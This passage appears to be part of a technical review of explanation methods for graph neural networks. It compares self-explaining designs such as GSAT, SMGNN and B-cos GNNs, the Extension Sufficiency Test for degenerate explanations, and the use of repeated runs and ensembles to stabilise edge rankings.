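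Han and colleagues propose a stricter check, that an explanation method should be able to recover the network if the network is itself linear. Gradients pass this check for the logit of the four-neighbour node. GNNExplainer doesn't, because its mask of 1, 1, 0, 0 doesn't recover the contributions of 3, 1, −2 and 0. But GNNExplainer is designed to find edges that preserve the prediction, not to measure contributions, so even this check assumes a particular purpose for explanations.

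### Someone has to choose the question

People who use explanations often need to make a decision, and being told that both rankings are right may not help them. *Position* (2026), a paper on the stability of explanations, accepts that methods can measure different things but says that in a clinic, differing explanations must still lead to usable guidance. It concludes that people should name the explanation method when they call a model's explanations stable, just as they should name the test when they call a result statistically significant.

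Di Mauro and colleagues likewise don't recommend one intervention for every purpose. They ask researchers to report how they removed edges, which output and class they measured, and whether they removed arcs or whole edges. If the question doesn't settle how to remove an edge, they recommend testing both ways. Many practical questions do settle most of these choices:

| Question | Removal | Output | Unit |
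|---|---|---|---|
| Would the model have flagged this account without that payment? | Structural deletion | Predicted class | One arc |
| Which bonds support "mutagenic" over "not mutagenic"? | Structural deletion, if the result is a plausible molecule | Margin | Both arcs of a bond |
| In which layer does information from a distant node arrive? | Message suppression | Margin | One arc in one layer |

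An investigator can answer the question about the payment without an explainer, by deleting the payment, rerunning the model and checking whether it still flags the account. Explainers become necessary when the question is about sets of edges, because there are too many sets to try. If two methods then give different answers to the same question, they can't both be right, and testing the sets they propose can show which came closer.

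## The view that the model should supply its own explanation

Deletion tests and post-hoc explainers examine a finished model from outside, so someone has to choose how to alter the graph. A self-explaining GNN seems to avoid this choice. Its classifier $g$ receives only the subgraph that its extractor $e$ selects, and that subgraph is the explanation. If the extractor passes on four of a molecule's 20 bonds, the classifier can't have used the other 16, so there seems to be nothing left to dispute.

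Miao, Liu and Li (2022) made a strong case for this design in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. Post-hoc explainers that score fragments are subject to the same distribution shift as deletion tests. In a self-explaining GNN, the extractor and classifier train together, so the classifier learns from the same kind of subgraph it will later receive.

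Miao and colleagues also found that post-hoc explainers can overfit. On molecules labelled for mutagenicity, PGExplainer and GraphMask identified the known harmful groups well after five to ten rounds of training. After that, their explanations got much worse even though their training loss kept falling. Without known answers to check against, a user wouldn't know when to stop training. Across eight datasets, Miao and colleagues' self-explaining model, GSAT, matched known answers up to 20% better than earlier methods and improved prediction accuracy by up to 5%.

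This approach requires training a new model. A bank that already uses an ordinary GNN can replace it with a self-explaining one, but the new model's explanations don't apply to the old model's decisions.

### How GSAT, SMGNN and DIR limit the subgraph

An extractor that passes on the whole graph explains nothing, so the design has to restrict it. GSAT gives each edge a probability $p$, computed from the states of the two nodes it joins, and keeps the edge with that probability in each training pass. It then adds a penalty for every edge to the usual prediction loss. Up to a constant factor, the penalty for one edge is

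$$D(p, r) = p\,\ln(p/r) + (1-p)\,\ln\big((1-p)/(1-r)\big)$$

The user sets $r$, the probability of keeping an edge at which the penalty is zero. With $r = 0.7$, keeping an edge for certain adds a penalty of 0.36, so the extractor should do this only for edges that would hurt the prediction if they were randomly dropped. The penalty limits information instead of size, so an explanation can be large or consist of separate pieces. In one of Miao and colleagues' examples, the classes differ in whether a graph has two or three houses, and GSAT marked all the houses.

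This design weakens the claim that the classifier can't have used anything outside the explanation. With $r = 0.7$, the penalty for always dropping an edge is 1.20, higher than the penalty for always keeping it, so unimportant edges tend to settle near 0.7 rather than 0. In 2026, Azzolin and colleagues tested GSAT models that scored nodes. In most of these models, the explanation contained only nodes with scores above 0.9. A node with a score of 0.7 would be left out of the explanation, but the classifier would still receive its messages at 70% strength.

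*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) introduces SMGNN, which uses size and entropy penalties like GNNExplainer's but applies them while the model itself is being trained. Unimportant parts of the graph then get scores near 0. DIR, an earlier design, instead keeps a fixed share $K$ of each graph. With $K = 10\%$, a graph of 50 nodes always gets a five-node explanation, even if the relevant motif has three nodes or twelve.

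### Attention as an explanation

A GAT learns a weight for every edge, but these weights don't necessarily explain its predictions. Its softmax gives every neighbour a positive weight, so the classifier still receives information from all of them. Miao and colleagues add that a GAT has several weights for each edge, at least one per layer, and that it is far from obvious how to combine them. They also cite studies of language models in which the inputs with the most attention didn't always dominate the output.

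Shin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, argue that much of the problem comes from averaging an edge's weights over the layers. Their method, GATT, finds every place where an edge appears in the computation of a node's label. It multiplies the edge's weight there by all the later weights on the way to the output, then adds up the results.

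In one of their two-layer GATs, the arc from node 40 to node 27 has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the second. When the model labels node 27, the first-layer message has to pass through node 27's connection to itself in the second layer, which also has a weight of 0.25. The arc's score is therefore $0.25 + 0.9\times0.25 = 0.475$, while averaging the two weights would give 0.575. Unlike a plain average, the GATT score also depends on which node's label is being explained, which answers the main objection Ying and colleagues raised in 2019.

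Shin and colleagues then weakened one edge at a time and compared the scores with the drop in the predicted class's probability. For a two-layer GAT on Cora, the correlation was 0.85 for GATT and 0.18 for averaging. For GATv2, GATT's correlation was only 0.10, so the method doesn't work equally well for all attention networks. On the GAT, simply adding up an edge's weights, without multiplying by the later ones, gave 0.77, so most of GATT's gain over averaging may come from giving more credit to edges near the node, which appear more often in the computation. They didn't test this with a ranking by distance alone.

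They also weaken an edge in an unusual way, by setting its raw attention score to zero before the softmax, which raises the edge's weight if the score was negative.

GATT also did well against known answers. On the infection task, its AUROC was 0.998 for a three-layer GAT, compared with 0.879 for averaging and 0.947 for Integrated Gradients. So attention can give useful edge scores for an ordinary GAT. But GATT is still a calculation applied after training, with its own definition of importance. It doesn't account for what a message contains, so an edge with a weight of 0.9 gets a high score even if its message is all zeros.

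### How an irrelevant node can carry the label

Early tests cast doubt on self-explaining GNNs. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) compared explanations from several designs with random subgraphs of the same size. On a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they can enter the brain, they ran each model on its explanation alone. For a design called GISST, this changed whether the prediction was correct for 29% of molecules, compared with 21% for random subgraphs, although the results varied a lot between runs. For one version of another design, PIGNN, the figures were 7% and 20%, so its explanations were clearly better than chance. On another dataset, BA-2Motifs, the same version did worse than chance.

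In *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, Azzolin and colleagues identified a more basic problem. The classifier sees only the selected subgraph, but the extractor sees the whole graph, so it can work out the label first and pass it to the classifier through its choice of subgraph.

Their example is an artificial dataset called RBGV. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, and its label is positive if there are more blue nodes than red. Every graph also contains one green node and one violet node, which have no edges and don't affect the label. Consider this model:

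$$e(G) = \begin{cases}\text{green node} & \text{if red} \ge \text{blue}\\ \text{violet node} & \text{if blue} > \text{red}\end{cases} \qquad g(R) = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } R \text{ is green}\\ 1 & \text{if } R \text{ is violet}\end{cases}$$

For a graph with 12 red and 15 blue nodes, the extractor counts the colours and passes the violet node to the classifier, which outputs "positive". The model is always right, but its explanation is a violet node that appears in every graph, and a reader wouldn't learn from it that the model counts red and blue nodes. An equally accurate model could use green for positive and violet for negative, so the same explanation could accompany opposite labels.

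Azzolin and colleagues prove that training can reward such explanations, which they call degenerate. The theorem assumes that each graph fully determines its label and contains an anchor set, meaning one marker node for each class, like the green and violet nodes. It also assumes that the extractor's scores take only their highest or lowest value, and that the explanation can't be empty. Under these assumptions, an extractor that selects the marker for the correct label and a classifier that predicts the label from that marker can together achieve the lowest possible expected loss. This holds for the GSAT, SMGNN, LRI, CAL and GMT-lin designs.

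In GSAT and SMGNN, selecting a single marker node minimises the training loss. The predictions are perfect, so the prediction loss is zero, and one node is the smallest explanation allowed, so the penalty is as low as it can be. If the label really depends on a five-node house, selecting the house incurs five times the penalty of selecting one marker, so the training objective favours the degenerate explanation.

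An extended version of the theorem allows small subgraphs as markers and doesn't require every graph to contain the same ones. The analysis also applies to models that score edges, so a common carbon–hydrogen bond could play the role of the violet node. But the theorem shows only that such solutions exist. Finding out whether training reaches them requires experiments, with a test that can recognize them.

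### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The usual fidelity scores can miss the problem in RBGV. RFid− deletes only edges, which have no effect on a model that counts nodes. Fid− keeps only the explanation, and a green node alone passes because zero red and zero blue nodes still give a negative label. A violet node fails, since the label changes from positive to negative. Fid+ makes the green node look necessary because removing it leaves the classifier without a marker.

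Azzolin and colleagues therefore propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which considers every graph that contains the explanation $R$ and lies within the original graph $G$:

$$\text{EST}(R,G) = \max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. In their experiments, the test rejects an explanation if any of these graphs changes the predicted class or makes the model highly uncertain. For the graph with 12 red and 15 blue nodes, deleting four blue nodes changes the label even though the violet node is still there, so EST rejects the explanation. Because EST takes the maximum difference, one large difference is enough for rejection, whereas an average could hide it among many small ones.

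There are too many such graphs to try them all, so the practical version of the test draws 50 at random. It keeps each node outside the explanation with probability one half, then does the same for the remaining edges. If a graph has 60 red and 40 blue nodes, one draw has about a 2% chance of leaving more blue than red, so 50 draws detect the problem about 60% of the time. With 80 red and 20 blue nodes, 50 draws would almost never detect it. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence than failing it.

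Someone who controls a model's training can also plant degenerate explanations, for example to hide the model's use of a protected attribute. To compare the scores, Azzolin and colleagues used versions of GSAT, DIR and SMGNN whose explanations they knew to be unfaithful. MNISTsp consists of images of handwritten digits converted into graphs of small patches, and SST2P consists of short texts with one comma and one full stop added to each. The table gives the range over the three models. "Swap" is a sufficiency score that replaces everything outside the explanation with part of another graph. For the last column, the models' explanations contained all the relevant information, so a good score should reject almost none of them.

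| Score | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P | Sufficient explanations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid− | 12–32% | 65–93% | 21–70% | 8–51% | 1–22% |
| Fid+ | 15–27% | 38–58% | 4–5% | 9–44% | not tested |
| RFid− | 0–11% | 99% | 70–75% | 4–14% | 0–15% |
| Swap | 0–3% | 99% | 99% | 7–14% | 35–93% |
| EST | 48–49% | 100% | 94–97% | 49–62% | 1–7% |

EST was the most reliable overall, but it still accepted about half of the unfaithful explanations on RBGV. For GSAT on that dataset, increasing the number of draws raised EST's rejection rate to about 65%. On MNISTsp and MUTAG, the swap score is excellent at rejecting unfaithful explanations, but it also rejects many sufficient ones.

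Distribution shift can still cause false alarms with EST. Since the test uses the maximum, one unfamiliar graph is enough to reject a good explanation. EST rejected 1–7% of sufficient explanations, which is reassuring, but the results come from only two datasets. Azzolin and colleagues accept some false alarms because they consider missing an unfaithful explanation worse.

EST also can't detect redundant edges. The entire graph always passes because there is nothing outside it to change, and a correct explanation still passes with 20 irrelevant edges added. It therefore makes sense to report the explanation's size alongside its EST result.

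### What models did without manipulation

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three designs normally, with settings that encouraged small explanations. The table leaves out two DIR models that learned too little to be worth explaining. The last column describes only example explanations.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background patches |
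| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet nodes |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Individual atoms |
| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | A violet or blue node |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Individual atoms |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | One red or blue node |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and common words |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
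| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The whole graph |

The SMGNN result on MNISTsp is the clearest failure. The model recognized most digits, but its explanations matched the digit's location worse than guessing (AUROC 0.43). However, its sparsity penalty was 100 times as strong as the paper's standard setting. With standard settings on SST2P, SMGNN's explanations were good. Strong pressure for small explanations is probably an important cause of these failures, but it can't be the only one, since GSAT failed on MUTAG with its standard settings.

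GSAT's explanations on RBGV are easier to mistake for good ones. In one run, it usually marked a single blue node when blue was more common and a single red node when red was. These nodes are relevant, but the model had to count all the others too. GNNExplainer similarly kept one black edge in Schlichtkrull and colleagues' colour-counting task. In the GSAT run, Fid− rejected 0.9% of the explanations, RFid− rejected none and EST rejected 58.7%.

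GSAT on MNISTsp and SMGNN on SST2P show that self-explaining models can work well, but GSAT got a perfect EST result on SST2P only because it selected everything. A user can't tell from a model's design which case applies, so its explanations need the same outside tests as a post-hoc explainer's.

RBGV is difficult partly because no small subgraph can express "more blue than red". To address this, Azzolin and colleagues pair a self-explaining GNN with a simple linear rule on the summed node features in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. On a colour-counting task, the combined model relied on the rule alone and reached 100% accuracy. On a task that required both a cycle and at least two red nodes, it used both parts, and removing either one reduced accuracy from 100% to 50–60%.

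The combined models also relied mainly on the rule in many runs on two real datasets, one of molecules and one of short texts. For those runs, a ranking of edges would explain little of the prediction. But the subgraph part still consists of an extractor and a classifier, so it could encode the label in an irrelevant node.

### B-cos GNNs

Two designs from 2026 don't select a subgraph at all. They restrict the network's mathematics so that its output splits exactly into contributions from the input. Groß and colleagues do this with B-cos units, which replace the usual combination of a linear layer and a ReLU. For an input $x$ and a weight vector $\hat w$ of length 1, a unit outputs

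$$|c|^{B-1}\,(\hat w\cdot x)$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the angle between $x$ and $\hat w$. The setting $B$, usually 2, determines how strongly the unit favours inputs that point in the same direction as its weights.

Suppose a node receives the messages $(3, 0)$ from neighbour A and $(0, 4)$ from neighbour B, and adds them to get $x = (3, 4)$. If $\hat w = (1, 0)$, the cosine between $x$ and $\hat w$ is 0.6, so the output is $0.6\times3 = 1.8$. For this input, the unit acts like a linear layer with weights $(0.6, 0)$, so A contributes 1.8 and B contributes nothing. If every layer works this way and the network adds its messages, the whole model reduces to one set of linear weights for each input. Multiplying these weights by the node features gives contributions that sum exactly to the logit.

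B-cos GNNs matched known answers very well, with a Jaccard index of 0.84 on BA-2Motifs, 0.96 on the molecules with two halogens and 0.91 on a digit dataset similar to MNISTsp. GSAT scored 0.57, 0.48 and 0.61, although Groß and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published accuracy on every dataset. B-cos GNNs took about one millisecond to produce an explanation, compared with roughly 300 for GNNExplainer. But each score comes from a different trained model, so some of the advantage may come from B-cos networks learning the intended pattern more often, rather than from better explanations.

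The effect on accuracy depends on the data. The F1 score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on NCI1, a dataset of compounds tested against lung cancer, and from 0.79 to 0.73 on an HIV dataset, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on the digits. The method works only for networks that add their messages, which rules out attention, and Groß and colleagues recommend it only for classification. It scores nodes and their features but not edges, which they leave for future work.

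An exact sum is also not unique to B-cos networks. Groß and colleagues note that one can rewrite a ReLU network as a linear map for each input too. They argue that B-cos contributions are more meaningful because a unit responds strongly only when its input resembles its weights. That property is a reason to expect clearer explanations, but it doesn't follow from the sum being exact.

### APEX

In *A Polynomial Architecture–Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann–Shapley Attribution in GNNs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) build a network for which they can exactly compute an existing definition of importance, the Aumann–Shapley value. This extends the Shapley value to quantities that vary continuously. Along a straight line from the baseline, it is the same as Integrated Gradients, which software normally only approximates.

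Their framework, APEX, uses a version of GIN called PolyGIN, which replaces each ReLU with $z + \theta z^2$, where $\theta$ is learned. Each block can at most double the degree of the polynomial, so after $L$ blocks the logit is a polynomial of degree at most $2^L$ in the node features, and its gradient has degree at most $2^L - 1$. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard technique, integrates a polynomial of this degree exactly from its values at $2^{L-1}$ points.

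A single point is enough for one block. If the logit is $x + x^2$ and $x = 3$, the gradient at the midpoint, $x = 1.5$, is 4, and multiplying it by 3 gives the exact logit, 12. Eight points are enough for the four blocks that Feng and colleagues used, and the only error left in their experiments was from rounding.

PolyGIN was less accurate than an ordinary GIN on four of five datasets, by less than one percentage point each time, and slightly more accurate on the fifth. It sometimes needed much longer training, such as 800 passes through the Mutagenicity data instead of 100. It can't use ReLUs, attention or batch normalization, and the guarantee covers logits but not probabilities. The number of points also doubles with every block, so a ten-block network would need 512.

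APEX scores node features and adds them up for each node, so it doesn't score edges either. In principle, the same approach should work for edge weights. In each block, multiplying the messages by the edge weights would raise the degree by one, and the rest of the block would then double it. With four blocks, the gradient would have degree at most 29, which requires 15 points instead of eight.

### Exact sums that divide the credit differently

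APEX removes the approximation error that can make two runs of Integrated Gradients disagree. It still depends on the baseline, which Feng and colleagues set to zero for all features, and on the decision to use a straight path. B-cos contributions also add up exactly, but they follow a different definition. The node with neighbours A and B shows how far apart exact answers can be:

| Method | Edge from A | Edge from B | Sum |
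|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos contributions | 1.80 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 2.95 | −1.15 | 1.80 |
| Shapley value | 2.40 | −0.60 | 1.80 |
| Occlusion | 1.80 | −1.20 | 0.60 |

The first three methods divide the output of 1.8 without any error, yet they disagree about B. B's message points in a direction that the unit doesn't respond to, which reduces the cosine from 1 to 0.6. Deleting the edge from B would therefore raise the output from 1.8 to 3. The B-cos contributions treat the factor of 0.6 as fixed, so they assign B zero, while the other methods account for B's effect on that factor.

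This resembles the choice between message suppression and structural deletion, which differ in whether they recompute the weights of the remaining messages. The B-cos score of zero is correct for someone who wants to know which messages supplied the 1.8 but, even though the sum is exact, wrong for someone who wants to know whether the edge from B held the output down.

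## The view that only repeated findings should be trusted

Someone with five different rankings of a molecule's bonds, and no reason to prefer one definition of importance over another, might trust only the findings that repeat. If a bond ranks near the top for several explainers, after several restarts and in models trained from different random seeds, its score is less likely to be an accident of one run. *On the Consistency of GNN Explainability Methods* (2023) makes a related kind of repetition a key requirement: post-hoc explainers should give similar explanations for slightly different graphs that get the same prediction.

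Agreement between explainers can make a finding much more reliable. Suppose a model uses 10 of a graph's 100 edges, and two explainers each include six of those 10 in their top-ten lists. An edge from one list then has a 60% chance of being right. If the explainers make their mistakes independently, the lists will share about 3.6 right edges and 0.18 wrong ones on average, so an edge on both lists has about a 95% chance of being right. But most of the 10 edges the model uses won't be on both lists. The 95% also depends on the mistakes being independent. If one explainer copies the other, the chance stays at 60%.

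### How much explanations change between runs

GNNExplainer starts each mask from random numbers, so two runs on the same model and graph can produce different results. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times per graph, for 100 steps each, and found that the rankings from different runs were often only weakly correlated. In a separate pilot, they tried training lengths of up to 1,600 steps and couldn't confirm that the rankings had stabilized at any of them.

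Part of the reason may be that GNNExplainer's objective only weakly constrains the order of the edges it keeps. On the four-neighbour node, the weights of the +3 and +1 edges both move towards 1. The Adam optimizer tends to take steps of similar size for large and small gradients, so the final order of the two edges can depend on their random starting values as well as on their contributions.

Weak correlation between restarts limits how accurate they can be on average. If many restarts have an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.2, their average correlation with the true ranking can't exceed $\sqrt{0.2}$, or about 0.45. This limit holds however one defines the true ranking, so one can calculate it without knowing that ranking.

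Self-explaining GNNs have a similar problem. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that models trained on the same data from different random seeds give inconsistent explanations. They attribute this to weak limits on explanation size, which let the extractor keep edges that the prediction doesn't need.

For example, a BA-2Motifs graph with a house has 26 edges, six of them in the house. Suppose two models both keep the house, but a weak size penalty lets each also keep 10 of the other 20 edges at random. On average, they share 11 of the about 21 edges that at least one of them keeps. Their explanations look quite different, with a Jaccard index of about 0.52, even though they agree completely on the edges that matter.

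A stronger penalty would help here, but people often choose its strength by validation accuracy. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason the penalty ends up too weak, along with differences between graphs. Presumably, graphs that need many edges lose accuracy first under a strict penalty, so a penalty weak enough for them leaves unnecessary edges in the others.

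Small changes to a graph can also drastically alter post-hoc explanations without changing the model's prediction, as Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024).

### Combining separately trained models

The 2025 paper's remedy is to train an ensemble of models from different seeds and combine their edge scores for the same graph, most simply by averaging. In the house example, the six house edges would average close to 1 and the other 20 about 0.5, so the house would rank highest. Tai and colleagues report that redundancy is hard to eliminate but that ensembles reduce its harm, making explanations more consistent and more accurate.

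In the follow-up experiments by Tai, Liu and colleagues, when SMGNN predicted from its explanations on BA-2Motifs, its accuracy was 95.5% for single models and 100% for ensembles of five. The explanations may not be the only reason for the increase. With another way of adjusting the scores, accuracy stayed at 95.5% until the researchers briefly retrained the classifier, and then it also reached 100%.

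An ensemble of five models needs about five times the computation of one. Separately trained models can also reach their predictions in different ways, so the average explanation shows what they have in common, which may not be how the model in use made its prediction. If a bank uses only one of the five, and only that model depends on a particular payment, the payment's average score could be as low as 0.2.

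### Running a model on its own explanation

Repetition within a single model avoids this problem. *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* (Tai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) feeds a model's explanation back into the same model and compares the two sets of edge weights. If they are identical, the model is self-consistent on that graph, and its prediction can't change because the classifier receives the same weighted subgraph both times.

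In practice, the weights often change. On datasets where the correct edges are known, Tai and colleagues found that the weights of those edges stayed fairly stable and that most of the changes were on the other edges. They therefore train models to be self-consistent. After training a model normally, they freeze the part that computes the node states, then fine-tune the extractor and the classifier with an additional loss equal to the difference between the first and second sets of weights.

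In the follow-up paper, Tai and colleagues ask why the weights change. The extractor scores an edge from the states of its two end nodes, and those states depend on messages from their neighbours. On the second pass, the explanation has weakened many of those messages, which changes the node states and therefore the scores. The researchers suggest that some edges keep their scores because the model detects something in the end nodes themselves, while others score highly only because of their surroundings. They present this as an unproven hypothesis that fits the results.

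Distribution shift could also contribute. In the standard design, the extractor learns to score edges using node states from full graphs, but the second pass gives it node states from a weakened graph. An edge's score may then change only because these states differ from those the extractor was trained on.

Self-Denoising, the method that the paper proposes, uses these changes to correct the scores without any further training. If $m^{(1)}_{ij}$ and $m^{(2)}_{ij}$ are an edge's weights on the first and second pass, its new score is

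$$\tilde m_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \big(1-\eta\,\big|m^{(1)}_{ij}-m^{(2)}_{ij}\big|\big)\,m^{(1)}_{ij}\Big)$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an edge that matters has a weight of 0.80 on the first pass and 0.78 on the second, while an irrelevant edge has 0.90 and then 0.50. The irrelevant edge ranks higher at first. With $\eta = 1$, the scores become $0.98\times0.80 = 0.78$ and $0.60\times0.90 = 0.54$, which reverses the order. Any $\eta$ above 0.29 would do so. But if the irrelevant edge had stayed at 0.90 on the second pass, no value of $\eta$ would have moved it down.

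Setting $\eta$ too high can suppress useful edges, since their scores also vary a little. Tai and colleagues choose $\eta$ by briefly retraining the classifier on the corrected scores and checking validation accuracy, though they found 0.5 or 1 usually works well.

The table compares Self-Denoising with self-consistency training on two sets of molecules. It gives the average AUROC against known answers for ten GIN-based models of each design.

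| Design | BENZENE, original | BENZENE, Self-Denoising | BENZENE, consistency training | Mutagenicity, original | Mutagenicity, Self-Denoising | Mutagenicity, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No size penalty | 0.835 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.818 |
| CAL | 0.776 | 0.791 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.969 | 0.965 |
| SMGNN | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.983 |
| GSAT | 0.907 | 0.922 | 0.928 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.994 |

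Self-Denoising raised the AUROC in all 16 combinations of four designs and four datasets, although the gain was below 0.02 in 14 of them. Results with two other types of network were similar, with a few tiny losses. Applying the method before an ensemble gave better results than the ensemble alone. Even a small gain is worth having, because the method adds only 4–6% to the running time.

Self-consistency training often helped more, but on Mutagenicity it failed badly for the design without a size penalty. After training, the average edge weight was 99.99% of the maximum, so the explanation was practically the whole molecule. The model's prediction from its explanation always matched its original prediction, a perfect sufficiency result, but the AUROC fell from 0.917 to 0.818. Keeping every edge is the easiest way for a model to be self-consistent. Adding a size penalty, which turns this design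 into SMGNN, raised the AUROC to 0.983.

The size penalty can also be too strong. When Tai and colleagues increased it for SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, the scores of the motif's edges began to vary with their neighbours' scores. Accuracy was 95–97% under weaker penalties but fell to 81% under the strongest.

These results depend on the answer keys, and Tai and colleagues say earlier work had checked those keys against how such models decide. There is some reason to doubt the key for BA-2Motifs, because a GIN can solve that task by counting edges. The three papers also come from the same research group, and the Self-Denoising experiments reuse the trained models from the 2025 paper. By the standard of repetition, the results still need to be confirmed on models that someone else has trained.

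### Merging the rankings of two explainers

Shokouhinejad and colleagues combined different explainers instead of repeated runs. Their method, RankFusion, merges the edge rankings of Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which had done best on their malware detector. It replaces each explainer's scores with positions, numbered here so that the most important edge has the highest number. If an edge's two positions are close together, it gets the higher one. If they are far apart, it gets the position from the explainer whose subgraphs let the detector classify programs more accurately at the given subgraph size.

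Suppose a graph has 100 edges and "close" means within 10 positions. If Integrated Gradients puts an edge at position 90 and Guided Backpropagation puts it at 95, the edge gets 95. If Integrated Gradients puts an edge at 95 and Guided Backpropagation puts it at 40, the edge also gets 95, provided Integrated Gradients is the more accurate of the two.

Disagreement therefore doesn't lower an edge's position. Wherever Integrated Gradients is more accurate, every edge either keeps the position that method gave it or moves up by less than the threshold. RankFusion adjusts the better explainer's ranking, and its results can't show whether agreement identifies the right edges.

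The detector, a three-layer GCN, classified 94.7% of programs correctly from their full graphs. At every subgraph size, it was more accurate on RankFusion's subgraphs than on those of either explainer alone, but the gain over Integrated Gradients was modest. The test would have favoured RankFusion if the researchers used the same programs to decide which explainer was more accurate and to test the result. About 81% of the 2,656 programs were malicious, so the accuracy figures should be compared with the 81% that a model would score by labelling every program malicious.

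The same study tested stability by deleting a few random nodes or edges from each program's graph and keeping the versions that got the same prediction. Fid+ usually varied little across these versions, which shows that the explanations' quality was stable, but the explanations could still have contained different edges.

### When agreement is weak evidence

Agreement between two explainers isn't independent confirmation if they calculate nearly the same thing. For instance, GNNExplainer often keeps the edges with positive gradients, so when it and the gradient method select the same edge, their agreement counts as roughly one test. Adding three more gradient-based methods to the comparison could result in five methods agreeing because they share the same error.

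Explanations can also agree because they include everything, as when several explainers return every neighbour within reach. PageRank gives the same ranking after every restart and retraining because it ignores the model.

A small, repeatable explanation can still be unrelated to how a model makes its predictions. In the red-and-blue example from Azzolin and colleagues, the green node passes Fid− and is also perfectly self-consistent, because the extractor selects it again when we feed it back in alone.

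A method with no random step can give the same wrong answer on every run. Suppose a ReLU unit receives −3 along one edge and +2 along another. The sum is −1, so the unit outputs 0 and both edges have a gradient of 0 every time. But deleting the −3 edge would raise the output to 2. Someone who judged methods only by repeatability would prefer the gradient to a slightly noisy method that found this effect. Di Mauro and colleagues also note that even Integrated Gradients, which has no random step, can rank arcs with nearly equal scores in a different order on different computers.

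Averaging can be more misleading when methods measure different effects. In the earlier example of a node that averages three messages, removing the same two edges raised the logit by 2 under structural deletion and lowered it by 2 under message suppression. The average of the two effects is 0, which suggests that these edges don't matter, although they do under both definitions.

The same difficulty arises in research on images. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026) note that combining explanations has produced some good results but has limited theoretical justification, and they study when it works and when it fails.

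### What repeating one method can fix

Most of these objections apply to agreement between methods, or to treating stability as proof that an explanation is right. They don't apply to the more modest claim that repeating one method on one model removes one source of error. All the runs use the same definition of importance and the same model weights, so differences between them can't come from either.

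Averaging over restarts can bring a ranking much closer to the true one. Suppose GNNExplainer's restarts correlate with one another at 0.2, and each correlates with the true ranking at 0.4. If we average each edge's rank over five restarts, the correlation with the true ranking rises to 0.67. With 20 restarts, it reaches 0.82. But if the single runs have no correlation with the true ranking, the average has none either. And if every run gives the four-neighbour node's −2 edge a weight near zero, the average will also be near zero, even though the edge is strong evidence against the class.

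Restarts also show which parts of a ranking are too noisy to use. An edge that ranks 2nd in one run may rank 40th in another, so someone who ran the explainer only once could report it as the second most important edge in the graph. If an edge ranks between 1st and 3rd in five runs, its score is reasonably stable under that method, whether or not the method is right.

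## Whether one right set of edges exists

Averaging over restarts can bring a ranking closer to the true one only if a true one exists. People who score explainers against a known answer usually assume it does, while people who think explainers measure different things often deny it. For some models, even with only two edges, we can write down everything the model computes and still find several sets of edges that are equally valid explanations.

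### When either of two edges is enough

Suppose a model's output depends on two edges with weights $a$ and $b$:

$$f = \min(1,\ a+b)$$

Both edges are present, so $a = b = 1$ and the output is 1. Deleting either edge alone leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. A network can compute this with a single ReLU, as $1 - \text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$.

The gradient gives each edge 0, because $a+b$ is 2, well above the cap, so a tiny change in either weight has no effect. Occlusion also gives each edge 0, because the output stays at 1 when either edge is removed alone. Integrated Gradients gives each edge ½. It raises both weights together from 0 to 1 and averages each edge's gradient along the way, which is 1 until the weights reach 0.5 and 0 after that, when the output is capped. The Shapley value is also ½, because it averages over both orders of adding the edges, and each edge adds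 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second.

A mask learner such as GNNExplainer is trained to give a high output, with a small penalty per unit of edge weight. Any weights $a$ and $b$ that add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3, are equally good. The entropy term then favours weights of 0 and 1, which leaves two equally good masks that each keep one edge. Training keeps the first edge if $a$ starts at 0.52 and $b$ at 0.50, and the second if we swap the starting values.

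Each of these results is correct under its own definition. Zero is correct if the question is whether deleting one edge would change the output, ½ if the goal is to divide the output fairly, and either edge alone if the goal is to find the smallest set that preserves the prediction. A counterfactual explainer would return both edges, since the output changes only when both are deleted.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network like this one to argue that gradients and occlusion fail when a signal is saturated. This is a failure only if an input's importance is defined as its share of the output.

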